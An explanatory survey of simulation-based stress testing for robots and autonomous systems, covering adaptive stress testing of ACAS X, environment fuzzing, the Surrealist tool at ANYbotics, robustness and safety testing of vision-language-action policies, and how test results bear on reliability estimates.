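A competition for drone testing tools shows why tests should be scored for variety as well as for failures. MazraehKhatiri's doctoral dissertation, *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2026), describes the competition's first two years, which attracted 11 tools. Entrants placed obstacles in a simulated drone's path and earned more points the closer it flew to them. One tool, DeepHyperion-UAV, used illumination search. In the second year, the organisers limited each entry to 20 tests and introduced separate scores for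 failures and for how much the tests differed. Otherwise an entrant could do well with 20 small variations of a single crash.

Another way to find different failures is to work backwards from collisions. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, estimated how likely a collision was from each possible state of a traffic scene, then used those estimates to generate many failures, with the more probable ones appearing more often. The number of states makes this difficult. Each vehicle in their simulation had 900, so two vehicles had 810,000 combinations and five had about 590 trillion. They therefore analysed the tested car with one other car at a time and trained a neural network to combine the results. In simulations with two and five cars, the method found more failures than the baseline methods.

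### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing applies reinforcement learning to the search for the most likely failure. The searcher doesn't control the robot. It controls the disturbances around it, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other people, and receives rewards as follows:

1. At each time step, the searcher chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. Probable disturbances cost little, and improbable ones cost a lot.
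2. If the run ends in a failure, the searcher receives a fixed bonus.
3. If it ends without one, the searcher pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how close the run came to a failure.
4. The searcher uses the total to adjust its choices, then starts another run.

The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances has the highest total. The bonus must be large enough that a sequence that causes a failure always earns more than one that doesn't. Once the searcher has found a failure, it can raise its reward only by finding a more probable way to cause one.

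The driving study by Corso and colleagues provides numbers for an example. In each step of 0.18 seconds, another car drives normally with a probability of 0.976, makes a particular moderate speed change with a probability of 0.01, and makes a particular hard one with a probability of 0.001. Suppose that a collision within ten steps requires either one hard acceleration or two moderate ones, at particular moments. The probabilities are

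one hard: 0.001 × 0.976^9 ≈ 0.0008, with a log reward of −7.1

two moderate: 0.01^2 × 0.976^8 ≈ 0.00008, with a log reward of −9.4.

The searcher would therefore report the hard acceleration, which is about ten times as probable as the two moderate ones. But the "most likely" failure is always the most likely according to the model, and here the researchers had no driving data and chose the probabilities themselves. If they had made hard accelerations a hundred times rarer, the searcher would have reported the two moderate ones instead.

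Lee and colleagues carried out the search with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. At each branch, it picks the choice with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward after that choice so far, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has made that choice, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for choices it has rarely tried, so the search returns to them now and then instead of repeating an early success. When it reaches a point that isn't in the tree yet, it finishes the run with random choices.

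### Near-collisions in the air

The researchers tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other.

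The prototype came as a finished program whose internal state the researchers couldn't see. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the simulator, with its models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, was too complicated to control piece by piece. The search algorithm therefore chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the researchers could replay any near-collision exactly.

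Lee and colleagues used a tree search to look for near-collisions between aircraft. In 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 search iterations each, it found near-collisions in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 iterations each, it found 25. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the tree search.

The researchers started with encounters that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the searcher then chose the pilots' movements to cause one, so the 18% isn't ACAS X's failure rate. In separate simulations of about 6 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, roughly 20% fewer than TCAS.

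The 82 two-aircraft encounters in which the search found no near-collision are also hard to interpret, because either none was possible or the search missed one. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes measures of how thoroughly a search has covered the possibilities, such as the size of the largest untested gap. These can help testers decide when to stop, but testing every combination of closely spaced parameter values soon becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows.

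In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. An instruction to climb was sensible when ACAS X issued it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, their aircraft was below the other one and climbed towards it. In other failures, a pilot first flew against the instruction, or suddenly changed altitude as the aircraft were about to pass.

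Some of the three-aircraft failures revealed a weakness in the design. The aircraft coordinate in pairs so that one climbs and the other descends. Normally, an aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they go around it. In these encounters, all three got conflicting messages, so the system told all three to fly at the same vertical speed and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem and was working on it, but the search found it without being directed to it.

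Designers should not necessarily fix every failure that a search finds. They could make ACAS X intervene earlier in case a pilot manoeuvres suddenly, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. The simulator also left out the advance warnings that make such manoeuvres less likely. Lee and colleagues considered these cases extremely rare and left the designers to decide whether earlier intervention was worth the extra alerts.

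The method can also compare two versions of a system, which is useful after an update. The researchers ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the searcher for a near-collision with one but not the other. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction, kept the ten best results from each encounter, and found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X had and 39 that only TCAS had. Many of these were variations on the same encounter, so a fairer comparison counts starting encounters, 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The result agrees with the much larger simulations but would be rather weak evidence alone.

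### Fuzzing a rover's surroundings

In *Fuzzing Mobile Robot Environments for Fast and Automated Crash Detection*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan applied fuzzing to a robot's surroundings, varying the obstacles instead of the data. They used the Husky, the wheeled rover from the RIOT tests described earlier. In simulation, it had to drive out of one U-shaped obstacle and into another ten metres away without touching either. The second obstacle could be in eight places and face eight ways. The width and depth of each obstacle's opening could separately be set to 2, 3 or 4 metres. This gave 8 × 8 × 3^4, or 5,184, situations, all of which the rover could physically manage.

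The researchers ran each situation five times, because the same test can pass once and fail the next time. Of the 25,920 runs, 82.9% succeeded, 5.17% ended in a collision, and 11.8% ended with the rover giving up. The researchers stored all the results before running three search methods on them, so that each method would get the same outcome for the same situation.

The first method chose situations at random. The second, Base-Fuzz, learned from passes and failures but treated every setting as a label with no physical meaning, so it could not use the fact that angles of 0 and 350 degrees are only 10 degrees apart. The third, Phys-Fuzz, also used physical measurements, such as how far the rover had to turn. It scored each run by its most dangerous second, using time to impact, which is how soon the rover would have hit something if it had carried on. Differences between short times counted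 more, with the difference between zero and one second weighted about six times as heavily as that between nine and ten. Phys-Fuzz predicted the danger of an untried situation from the scores of the most similar ones it had tried.

In seven days of computing time, Phys-Fuzz found 56.5% more failures than random choice, but only 7.0% more than Base-Fuzz. Most of the gain therefore came from learning, and the physical measurements added little. They might help more with a robot that crashes less often, because Phys-Fuzz can learn from near misses, whereas Base-Fuzz can't learn anything useful until the first crash. The Husky crashed about once in every 19 runs, so Base-Fuzz soon had a crash to learn from.

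The results also suggest that a search is worth the effort when random testing finds no failures in the time available, as happened with ACAS X. For the Husky, random testing was a reasonable start.

### From drones to a four-legged robot

MazraehKhatiri's own tool, Surrealist, starts from a record of something a robot has done. Its first test used a flight in which a drone went around a cargo container in a car park. Surrealist moved, resized and turned an obstacle in a simulator to make the simulated flight match the recorded one. From one starting point, these changes reduced the largest gap between the two paths (measured as if a leash joined the two drones) from 6.87 to 1.14 metres.

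In a second test, Surrealist began with a simulated flight that safely passed a building and added another obstacle. It kept changes that brought the drone closer to the obstacles, doubled the size of its steps after repeated success, and halved them when it stopped making progress. After trying about 37 situations on average, it had reduced the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle from 3.36 metres to zero. In the worst situations from ten such searches, the drone crashed in 25% of runs on average and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%.

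MazraehKhatiri then adapted the tool with ANYbotics, a Swiss company whose four-legged robot ANYmal inspects industrial plants. The adaptation needed only about 600 lines of new code but took three months, mostly because the company's software was large and complex. Engineers suggested changes, such as varying the robot's starting position as well as the obstacles, because ANYmal might see the same obstacle differently from another angle.

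For a pilot study, the researcher built five starting situations by hand and had Surrealist generate 429 harder versions intended to make an experimental navigation program, A, fail. The researcher then tested an improved program, B, on the same 429 versions, followed by 422 new ones generated to make B fail. The table shows how often ANYmal reached its goal.

| Situation | A, on tests made to defeat A | B, on the same tests | B, on tests made to defeat B |
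|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, first layout | 39.2% | 81.1% | 72.5% |
| Boxes, second layout | 42.1% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Corridor | 37.5% | 75.0% | 64.7% |
| Cylinders | 75.0% | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1% | 48.1% | 34.8% |
| All tests | 40.3% | 71.2% | 68.3% |

Comparing the first two columns exaggerates B's advantage, because those tests targeted A's weaknesses. A fairer comparison uses the tests made to defeat each program, and B still does better, by 68.3% to 40.3%. A company that reuses the old tests after each update would miss this bias.

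In the second box layout, B did much better on the tests made to defeat it than on those made to defeat A, so Surrealist had failed to find situations that were already known to be harder for B. Its search accepts only improvements, so it may well have got stuck in a local minimum.

Most of these failures would not have hurt anyone. The robot's safety system stopped it before an imminent collision in 42.2% of runs with A and 7.7% with B on the same tests. The remaining failures were probably mostly runs in which the robot ran out of time. In the pilot, B completed the tests much more often and needed its safety system less often, but these results provide little evidence about whether that system always works.

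### Did it find what people had missed?

After the pilot, ANYbotics used the tool for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next version. The results are confidential, so the evidence comes from a survey of eight engineers. All of them rated the tool effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures, and better than manual design at finding hard-to-predict edge cases. One wrote that they would not release new navigation software without testing it this way.

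The survey is good evidence that engineers found the tool useful, but weaker evidence of how much manual testing had missed, because nobody counted the failures each method found in the same amount of time. Only half the engineers considered the generated situations harder than their usual tests. The survey also covered a single company, and the person who ran the study had developed the tool.

ANYbotics later moved the tests to a faster simulator, which runs many robots at once on a graphics processor. This cut the time for 400 tests from more than four hours to less than ten minutes, so engineers could test a newly trained navigation model almost immediately. They could also repeat each test many times and record both the average success rate and the share of situations with at least one collision. The second measure matters because a situation that causes a crash in one run out of 20 barely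 changes the average success rate.

### Checking a simulated failure on the real robot

A failure in simulation may be a fault in the robot or a fault in the simulator. Engineers can separate the two by recreating the situation physically. For the restaurant robot, they could proceed as follows:

1. Replay the failure in simulation many times and note how often it recurs.
2. Change the situation slightly. If moving a chair by a centimetre makes the failure disappear, they are unlikely to reproduce it in a real room.
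3. Remove everything that isn't needed to cause it, as delta debugging does with messages.
4. Build what remains with real furniture and a soft dummy on a rail, and begin at low speed.
5. Compare the logs as well as the outcome. If the simulated robot lost sight of the guest behind a chair, the real one should lose sight of the dummy there too.

The number of physical runs needed to reproduce a simulated failure depends on how often the failure recurs. If it happens in 25% of simulated runs and the simulator is right, 11 physical runs give a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. If it happens in 5%, 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance. Three physical runs without the failure are therefore too few to rule it out.

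ANYbotics tests its robot in simulation before testing the real one. Most of the surveyed engineers found Surrealist very valuable for choosing which physical tests to run first, and one said that its test cases reflected problems the team later saw in the real world. When field tests revealed two new kinds of failure, the team also used Surrealist to try to reproduce them in simulation, where developers could study them without risking a robot. But the dissertation doesn't report how many simulated failures recurred on the real ANYmal, so readers can't tell how many were false alarms.

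The engineers were fairly comfortable using simulation to find bad navigation decisions. They worried more about perception, because the simulator left out sensor noise and simplified the obstacles. A search in such a simulator can find a corridor where the robot plans a poor route, but if the simulated robot can see every door, the search can't reveal that the real robot misses glass ones.

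## How do learned robot policies perform when their test conditions are changed?

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, with no separate program for perception. A different lamp or a bumped camera can therefore change where the arm goes. Engineers can't determine that effect by reading the code, so they have to change the conditions and run the robot again.

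### What a LIBERO score measures

Researchers usually score these models by their success rate on a fixed set of tasks. One widely used set is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Part of it, LIBERO-Spatial, has ten tasks whose instructions identify an object by its location, such as the bowl next to the plate. Developers fine-tune (further train) a model on demonstrations of these tasks, then test it on the same tasks, often in scenes that differ only slightly from the demonstrations.

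Scores on such tests are now very high. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 runs for each of three models, 50 on each of the ten tasks. π0-FAST succeeded in 96.8% of its runs, OpenVLA-OFT in 96.2% and π0.5 in 98.4%.

Chance is only a small part of the uncertainty in these figures. NVIDIA, which develops robot models, warns that a policy that succeeds in nine of ten runs might have a true success rate of 80% and have been lucky. The 95% interval for nine successes in ten runs is about 55% to 99.7%. For π0.5, which succeeded in 492 of 500 runs, the interval is much narrower, at 97% to 99%. But those 500 runs all took place in much the same ten scenes, so we would learn little about other scenes from more of them, just as more years in the same 20 restaurants would not reveal a problem with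 glass partitions.

Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup is always within 2 centimetres of one spot, and the robot's gripper tolerates an error of 3 centimetres. A policy that ignored the camera and always reached for that spot would succeed every time in training and in a test with the same layout, but it would miss if someone moved the cup 10 centimetres.

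Changing the test conditions also seems to lower scores on the LIBERO benchmark. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) summarises results from LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 version that alters the placement of objects, the wording of instructions, the starting state and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original fell to nearly zero. LIBERO-PRO attributes this to models memorising layouts and sequences of movements.

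### Moving the bowl, the lamp and the camera

For their own tests, Zhao and colleagues described each LIBERO-Spatial scene with 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the background and reflections. The instruction stayed the same. If a change meant the scene no longer matched the instruction, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate, a program shifted the objects just enough to make it match again. Even with only three settings for each number, there would be about 847 billion scenes, so the researchers had to choose which to run.

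One of their methods made small random changes to scenes. They ran each new scene four times and kept it if the model both succeeded and failed at least once. They later tested each model on a sample of the scenes kept for it. π0-FAST succeeded in 29.2% of runs, OpenVLA-OFT in 56.3% and π0.5 in 77.4%.

These figures don't show how often a small change makes a model fail. The selection left out scenes that the model handled in all four runs, which makes the model look worse, and scenes that it failed in all four, which makes it look better. It also included some easy scenes by chance, because a model that handles a scene 95% of the time still has a 19% chance of failing at least once in four runs.

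The models did much worse with larger changes. When the researchers drew the 25 numbers from their full permitted ranges, the models failed every attempt in most scenes. Out of about 800 such scenes, π0.5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about 179, OpenVLA-OFT in about 29, and π0-FAST in none. Some of these scenes may have been too hard for any policy, for instance because the camera barely showed the bowl.

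Everything in these scenes changed at once, so we can't tell from the scores whether the camera or the lamp caused the failures. NVIDIA makes a similar complaint about pass-or-fail scores in general, because a developer who knows only that the robot failed can't tell whether the cause was the object's colour, the phrasing of the instruction or a shifted camera. Tests that vary one factor at a time are better for finding the cause. According to Kim, LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the benchmark, covers seven kinds of change with 21 subtypes. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test method, VLATest, that varies lighting, camera viewpoint, objects and instructions.

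The wording of instructions needs separate tests, because a correct instruction can still cause a failure. Q-DIG keeps the task the same and searches for accurate instructions that make the model fail.

### Three ways to choose hard cases

Testing every model on the same fixed variations, such as those in LIBERO-Plus, lets testers compare models fairly and repeat the comparison after an update. But someone has to choose the variations in advance, so they may miss a weakness that only a new model has.

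Failure-aware generation adapts the tests to the model. Kanwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the results so far to predict, from the type, position and orientation of the objects, whether the model would fail in a new scene. Their program then favoured scenes where failure was likely and that differed from those it had already run. They tested four models on a simulated task, picking up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a spoon. They chose this task because it is simple and earlier studies had found the models did best at it.

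Each search ran 200 scenes, and the researchers repeated it ten times. The table shows the share of scenes in which the model failed.

| Model | Random scenes | Scenes chosen only to differ from earlier ones | Scenes chosen with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

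For GR00T, the classifier raised the number of failures from about 71 to 131 per 200 scenes. Choosing scenes only for variety hardly helped, so nearly all the gain came from predicting failures. The failures must therefore follow a pattern that a simple classifier can learn from fewer than 200 examples. They also covered slightly more of the table than the failures from random testing, so the search wasn't just repeating one bad position. (The last column gives the best of four versions of the method for each model, which flatters it a little.)

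Kanwal and colleagues report that GR00T's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%, but this was because their search picked harder scenes, not because the model changed. The lower figure applies only to those scenes. There was little point in searching for harder scenes for OpenVLA, since it failed in 19 out of 20 random ones.

Zhao and colleagues used the third approach, quality-diversity search. Their version, Q-DEG, sorts scenes into a grid by the activity inside the model when it first sees them, so testers don't have to choose the grid's features. Two scenes that look different to a person go into the same cell if they produce nearly the same activity.

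The researchers compared Q-DEG with a search that looked only for high failure rates. For two of the models, both searches found similar numbers of scenes with mixed results, but Q-DEG's scenes were more varied. For π0.5, the most robust of the three, Q-DEG also found more scenes with mixed results. The sorting is fairly crude because it reduces thousands of internal values to two numbers, which capture about half of the variation. Scenes that affect the model differently can therefore share a cell.

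The two studies used different simulators and tasks, so their failure rates can't show which search is better. A developer could reasonably use both a fixed set of tests, to compare this month's model with last month's, and a search, to find failures that the fixed set misses.

### Failing a task and causing harm

A robot arm that reaches for a bowl and misses has failed its task but probably harmed nothing. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured harm separately from task failure. They added a hazard to ordinary LIBERO scenes, keeping the task possible, and counted the runs in which the robot caused a particular kind of harm, such as damaging property or itself, or misusing a dangerous object.

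OpenVLA behaved unsafely in 64.9% of runs, and the other five models in 89.9% to 95.5%. Many of these runs would have passed the usual test of whether the robot completes its task. In one group of scenes, π0.5 completed 85.1% of its runs and behaved unsafely in 96.3%, so at least 81.4% were both successful and unsafe. In another group, no model ever completed the task, because they all went for the hazardous object instead of the right one. A success rate alone would not distinguish those runs from ordinary failures.

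The better models were unsafe more often when a hazard was present. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 97.1% of runs without a hazard, compared with 76.5% for the original. In runs with a hazard, it behaved unsafely 90.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the original. Two other pairs of related models differed in the same direction, though by less than 3 percentage points. Weak models often don't get far enough to do any damage, which may explain these differences. Luo and colleagues suspected the same about GR00T's low violation rate.

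The rates would be far lower in an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers kept adjusting each hazard until it caused unsafe behaviour or they ran out of attempts. Scenes adjusted against one model also triggered unsafe behaviour in the others, in 38% to 69% of single attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also built a guard, a small program that monitors the internal activity of π0 and stops the robot when it predicts harm. The guard cut the share of unsafe runs from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks from its training, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new tasks. It also reduced success in scenes without hazards, by 4 percentage points on the training tasks and 10 on the new ones.

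### When every model scores zero

Kim, of the South Korean company AgentAI, tested seven models on 68 simulated industrial scenes in which an arm had to pick up an object and place it on a target. All seven scored zero, while a scripted controller succeeded every time. One was a version of GR00T N1.6 that Kim had fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, where it scored 97.65%.

Kim concludes that success on academic benchmarks doesn't predict whether a robot is ready for industry. The result is certainly a reason not to assume that a LIBERO score will carry over to another simulator. But the models also failed the 20 of 68 scenes that were ordinary, with normal lighting, standard objects or central placement. Something more basic than hard conditions must have gone wrong, so the result is poor evidence about how the models handle such conditions.

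Octo-Small, a small open-source model, missed the object in 54 scenes and collided with something in the other 14. Kim suggests that it failed because it had learned from real camera images but received simulated ones captured from a screen, and because its movements were too imprecise for the task. A developer could perhaps correct both problems without making the model better at handling dim light or clutter.

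The description of the GR00T comparison is also inconsistent. In one passage, the camera, wording and starting conditions are the same in both simulators, while in another, the scenes and cameras differ. If they did differ, the change of simulator alone can't explain the fall from 97.65% to zero.

The study also has only one author, who ran the 68 scenes in one simulator and did not test a real robot. Other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the scores.

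The scripted controller's perfect score also depends on the conditions. In a separate experiment, Kim ran 10,000 simulations of a Franka arm, widely varying friction, weight, size, shape and other properties, and scripted control succeeded in only 33.3% of them. Scripted controllers can be brittle too, but engineers can describe some of their limits simply. For example, Kim estimates that success falls below 50% when the friction coefficient is less than about 0.49.

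A test is of little use for ranking models if they all fail it or all pass it. Kim tries to separate the models with a confidence score out of 100. The fine-tuned GR00T scores 49 because it was quick and never collided with anything. Any robot that has no collisions gets 25 points, even if it never moves, so GR00T's score may not show, as Kim suggests, that models learn to avoid collisions before they learn to complete tasks.

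### Are newer models less fragile?

Developers can object that these are problems of early models, and the study by Kanwal and colleagues partly supports them. It tested four models on random scenes generated in the same way. Of the two models from 2024, OpenVLA succeeded in 4.7% of scenes and π0 in 46.0%. The two from 2025, EO-1 and GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 63.3% and 64.4%.

That is a large improvement, but the classifier still found scenes in which the two newer models failed more than half the time. More capable models also did more harm in the tests with hazards. Newer models therefore seem much better at completing tasks in unfamiliar scenes, but not clearly safer. Models released since then may do better still, but the ANYmal tests showed that developers would have to run a new search against each one to find out.

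### Retraining on the failures

Developers can also train a model on the scenes that a search finds. In Q-DEG, Zhao and colleagues took the model's own shortest successful run in each scene with mixed results and trained the model to imitate it. They added 10% of the original training data so that the model would not forget the standard tasks. They then tested the model on the fifth of the scenes they had kept out of training and on scenes from the other two search methods.

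| Test scenes | π0-FAST, before and after | OpenVLA-OFT, before and after | π0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| From small random changes | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| From the search for failures only | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

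The gains carried over unevenly to scenes from other methods. OpenVLA-OFT improved by at least 21 percentage points on all three sets of hard scenes. π0.5 improved by 44 points on scenes from Q-DEG but by only 3 on scenes from the search that looked just for failures. π0-FAST improved by almost 20 points on the random changes but hardly at all elsewhere, even on scenes from the search that supplied its training data.

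All these scenes also vary the same 25 numbers in the same ten tasks, so the results provide no evidence about new objects, different instructions or a person's hand in the way. Learning to cope with a lamp on the left may not help a model when the bowl is wet.

Another limit is that retraining needs at least one successful run to imitate, so scenes in which the model failed all four times never entered the training data or the test sets. These may be the scenes that matter most, and the method can neither directly correct the model's failures in them nor measure whether it has improved. Someone would have to demonstrate the right movements, or find a way to learn from failed runs, which the researchers suggest as future work.

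Retraining had a cost on the standard tasks as well. Zhao and colleagues call it a minor drop, and as a change in success rate it mostly is. But the number of failures in 500 standard runs rose from 8 to 22 for π0.5 and from 16 to 52 for π0-FAST. If standard scenes make up most of a robot's work, it could fail more often overall after learning to handle the rare ones. (OpenVLA-OFT went from 19 failures to 31, which could be chance.)

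In some cases, it is also unclear whether the search itself helps. π0.5 was the only model with enough mixed results to retrain on scenes drawn at random from the full ranges. On scenes from the search for failures only, it scored 60.2% after this random training, slightly more than the 58.0% it scored after training with Q-DEG. On the other sets of hard scenes, it scored 10 to 11 points higher with Q-DEG. A developer with a fairly robust model might therefore try wide random variation first, since it needs no search algorithm.

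### From simulation to real arms

Weaknesses found in simulation also appear on real robots, although the samples are small. Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms in three tasks, such as placing a carrot on a bowl. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the researchers added hazards, the robots behaved unsafely in more than 80% of the ten trials per task. The arm picked up a knife in two of the tasks and knocked over cups in two.

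Zhao and colleagues tested their retrained model on a Kinova arm that had to reach for the correct bowl among several. In one task, the original model often moved towards an empty part of the table, which is consistent with its having partly memorised a position. They report that the version retrained with Q-DEG went to the bowl more consistently. Each version had only 20 trials per task, so a success rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%, and only a large improvement would be clearly distinguishable from chance. To succeed, the arm had to put its gripper round the rim of the bowl within three minutes, but it did not have to lift the bowl.

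Simulation can overstate or understate how well a policy performs in the real world. Simulated camera images may be cleaner than real ones, as the engineers at ANYbotics worried, but a model trained on real images may do worse in a simulator than in a real room. Kim cites RoboArena, a project that compares policies on real robots at many sites, for the argument that leaderboards based only on simulation underrate real performance.

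Learned video simulators are one attempt to narrow this difference. Google's Gemini Robotics team has evaluated its policies inside Veo, a model that generates video. The video model predicts what the camera would show after each movement, so nobody has to build the scene or set the friction by hand. Its pictures can look more like a real kitchen than an ordinary simulator's, but they can still be physically wrong. If the video shows a firm grip on a cup that would really have slipped, the test records a false success. Testers therefore have to check the predicted failures and a sample of the predicted successes on a real arm.

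Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that because hardware tests are slow and expensive, teams rely on narrow sets of real tests that can miss critical failures. They propose an active method that chooses which conditions to test on the real robot instead of working through a fixed list. If a trial takes five minutes, including the reset, one arm can complete 96 in an eight-hour day and would need more than 33 working days to complete the 3,200 runs that Q-DEG used for each model in simulation.

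## How can stress-test results be turned into a judgement about safety?

If a developer claims that the restaurant robot always stops for people, one run in which it hits a guest disproves the claim, as long as the situation could really occur and the oracle judged the run correctly. No number of clean runs can prove the claim in the same way. Bertolino and Strigini write in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults.

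Whether a robot fails many stress tests or none, the results do not show how often it will fail in real use, because the testers chose the cases. To estimate that rate, testers also need to know how often each situation occurs in practice.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing software. In debug testing, testers choose the inputs they think are most likely to cause a failure. Stress testing is one form of debug testing. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use. Developers can repair faults found by either method, but only operational testing measures reliability directly.

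Suppose the software has a single fault, which causes a failure with probability q in each operational test and d in each debug test. The developers notice the first failure and remove the fault completely. After T tests, the expected failure rate in use is

q(1 − q)^T with operational testing, and q(1 − d)^T with debug testing.

Debug testing therefore leaves the more reliable product if d is greater than q. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, the better method is roughly the one whose failure probability, multiplied by the number of tests the budget allows, is higher.

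Suppose the restaurant robot hits something on one in five crossings of a dark aisle, and crosses one on 1 trip in 10,000. Then q, the chance that an ordinary trip exposes the fault, is 2 in 100,000. If half of the stress tests use a dark aisle, d, the chance that a stress test exposes it, is 10%. Twenty stress tests have an 88% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 0.04% for 20 ordinary trips. The stress tests would be worth running even if each cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary trip.

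With two faults, however, ordinary trips can be the better test. Suppose the robot also clips a chair on 1 ordinary trip in 200, but the dark test aisle has no chairs in it. A team that tests only in that aisle will fix the fault in the dark and leave a failure rate of 0.5%. A team that runs 1,000 ordinary trips has a 99% chance of finding the chair fault. It will probably miss the fault in the dark, but once it fixes the chair fault, the remaining failure rate is only 0.002%.

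The second team's robot is about 250 times more reliable, but not necessarily safer. If the robot hits guests in the dark and only scratches furniture in the light, the first team has prevented more injuries. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, though they note that testers could apply the same analysis separately to each level of severity.

Teams using a development method called Cleanroom generally did no debug testing, and Frankl and colleagues report that this idea profoundly disturbed experienced developers of software such as flight controls. Their concern was reasonable for software that is already very reliable. Operational tests of such software hardly ever fail, so only debug testing offers some hope of improving it further. But debug testing can't show how reliable the software has become.

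The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that repairs never introduce new faults. The second assumption is doubtful for learned policies, because retraining π0.5 on hard scenes made it fail more often on standard ones.

### Testing by scenario or by the mile

Developers of automated vehicles face a similar choice. In mile-based testing, they drive or simulate many miles and test whatever situations arise. In scenario-based testing, they divide the operational design domain into kinds of situation, such as a cyclist crossing at a junction, and test each kind. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applied the 1998 model to this choice and found that neither method is always better.

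Suppose a developer can run 1,000 tests covering ten kinds of situation, and the vehicle's only fault makes it fail in 1% of cases of one kind. Scenario-based testing gives each kind 100 tests, while mile-based testing reaches each kind as often as it occurs on the road.

| Share of real driving made up by the faulty kind | Chance that scenario-based testing finds the fault | Chance that mile-based testing finds it |
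|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 63% |
| 40% | 63% | 98% |

If testers split scenario tests equally among n kinds of situation, scenario-based testing is better when the kind in which the vehicle has a fault makes up less than 1/n of real driving. If that kind makes up more, most of the scenario tests go to situations in which the vehicle has no fault.

This gives developers a good reason to use scenarios for dangerous situations, which are often rare. But finding more faults doesn't always make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of these without noticeably improving reliability.

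### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the vehicle fails in one scenario drawn at random from real use. If kind i makes up a share sᵢ of real scenarios and the vehicle fails in a fraction fᵢ of them, the overall probability is

s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ.

The restaurant robot's testers can use the same formula for its trips. Suppose they run 500 tests in a dark aisle and 500 on ordinary trips. The robot fails 100 of the dark-aisle tests and none of the ordinary ones.

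| | Trips with a dark-aisle crossing | Ordinary trips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real trips | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |
| Failure rate in the tests | 20% | 0% |
| Contribution to the overall rate | 0.002% | 0% |
| 95% upper limit on that contribution | about 0.0023% | about 0.6% |

The robot failed in 10% of all the tests, but that figure depends on how many tests the testers ran in the dark. Multiplying the failure rate in the dark (0.2) by the share of real trips made in the dark (0.0001) gives an estimate of 2 failures in 100,000 trips.

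However, by the rule of three, 500 ordinary trips without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as about 0.6% on such trips, which is 300 times the weighted estimate. The testers therefore know quite precisely how dangerous the dark aisle is but very little about the robot's overall failure rate, and more tests in the dark would not make that rate more certain. To bring the upper limit for ordinary trips down to 2 in 100,000, they would need about 150,000 such trips without a failure.

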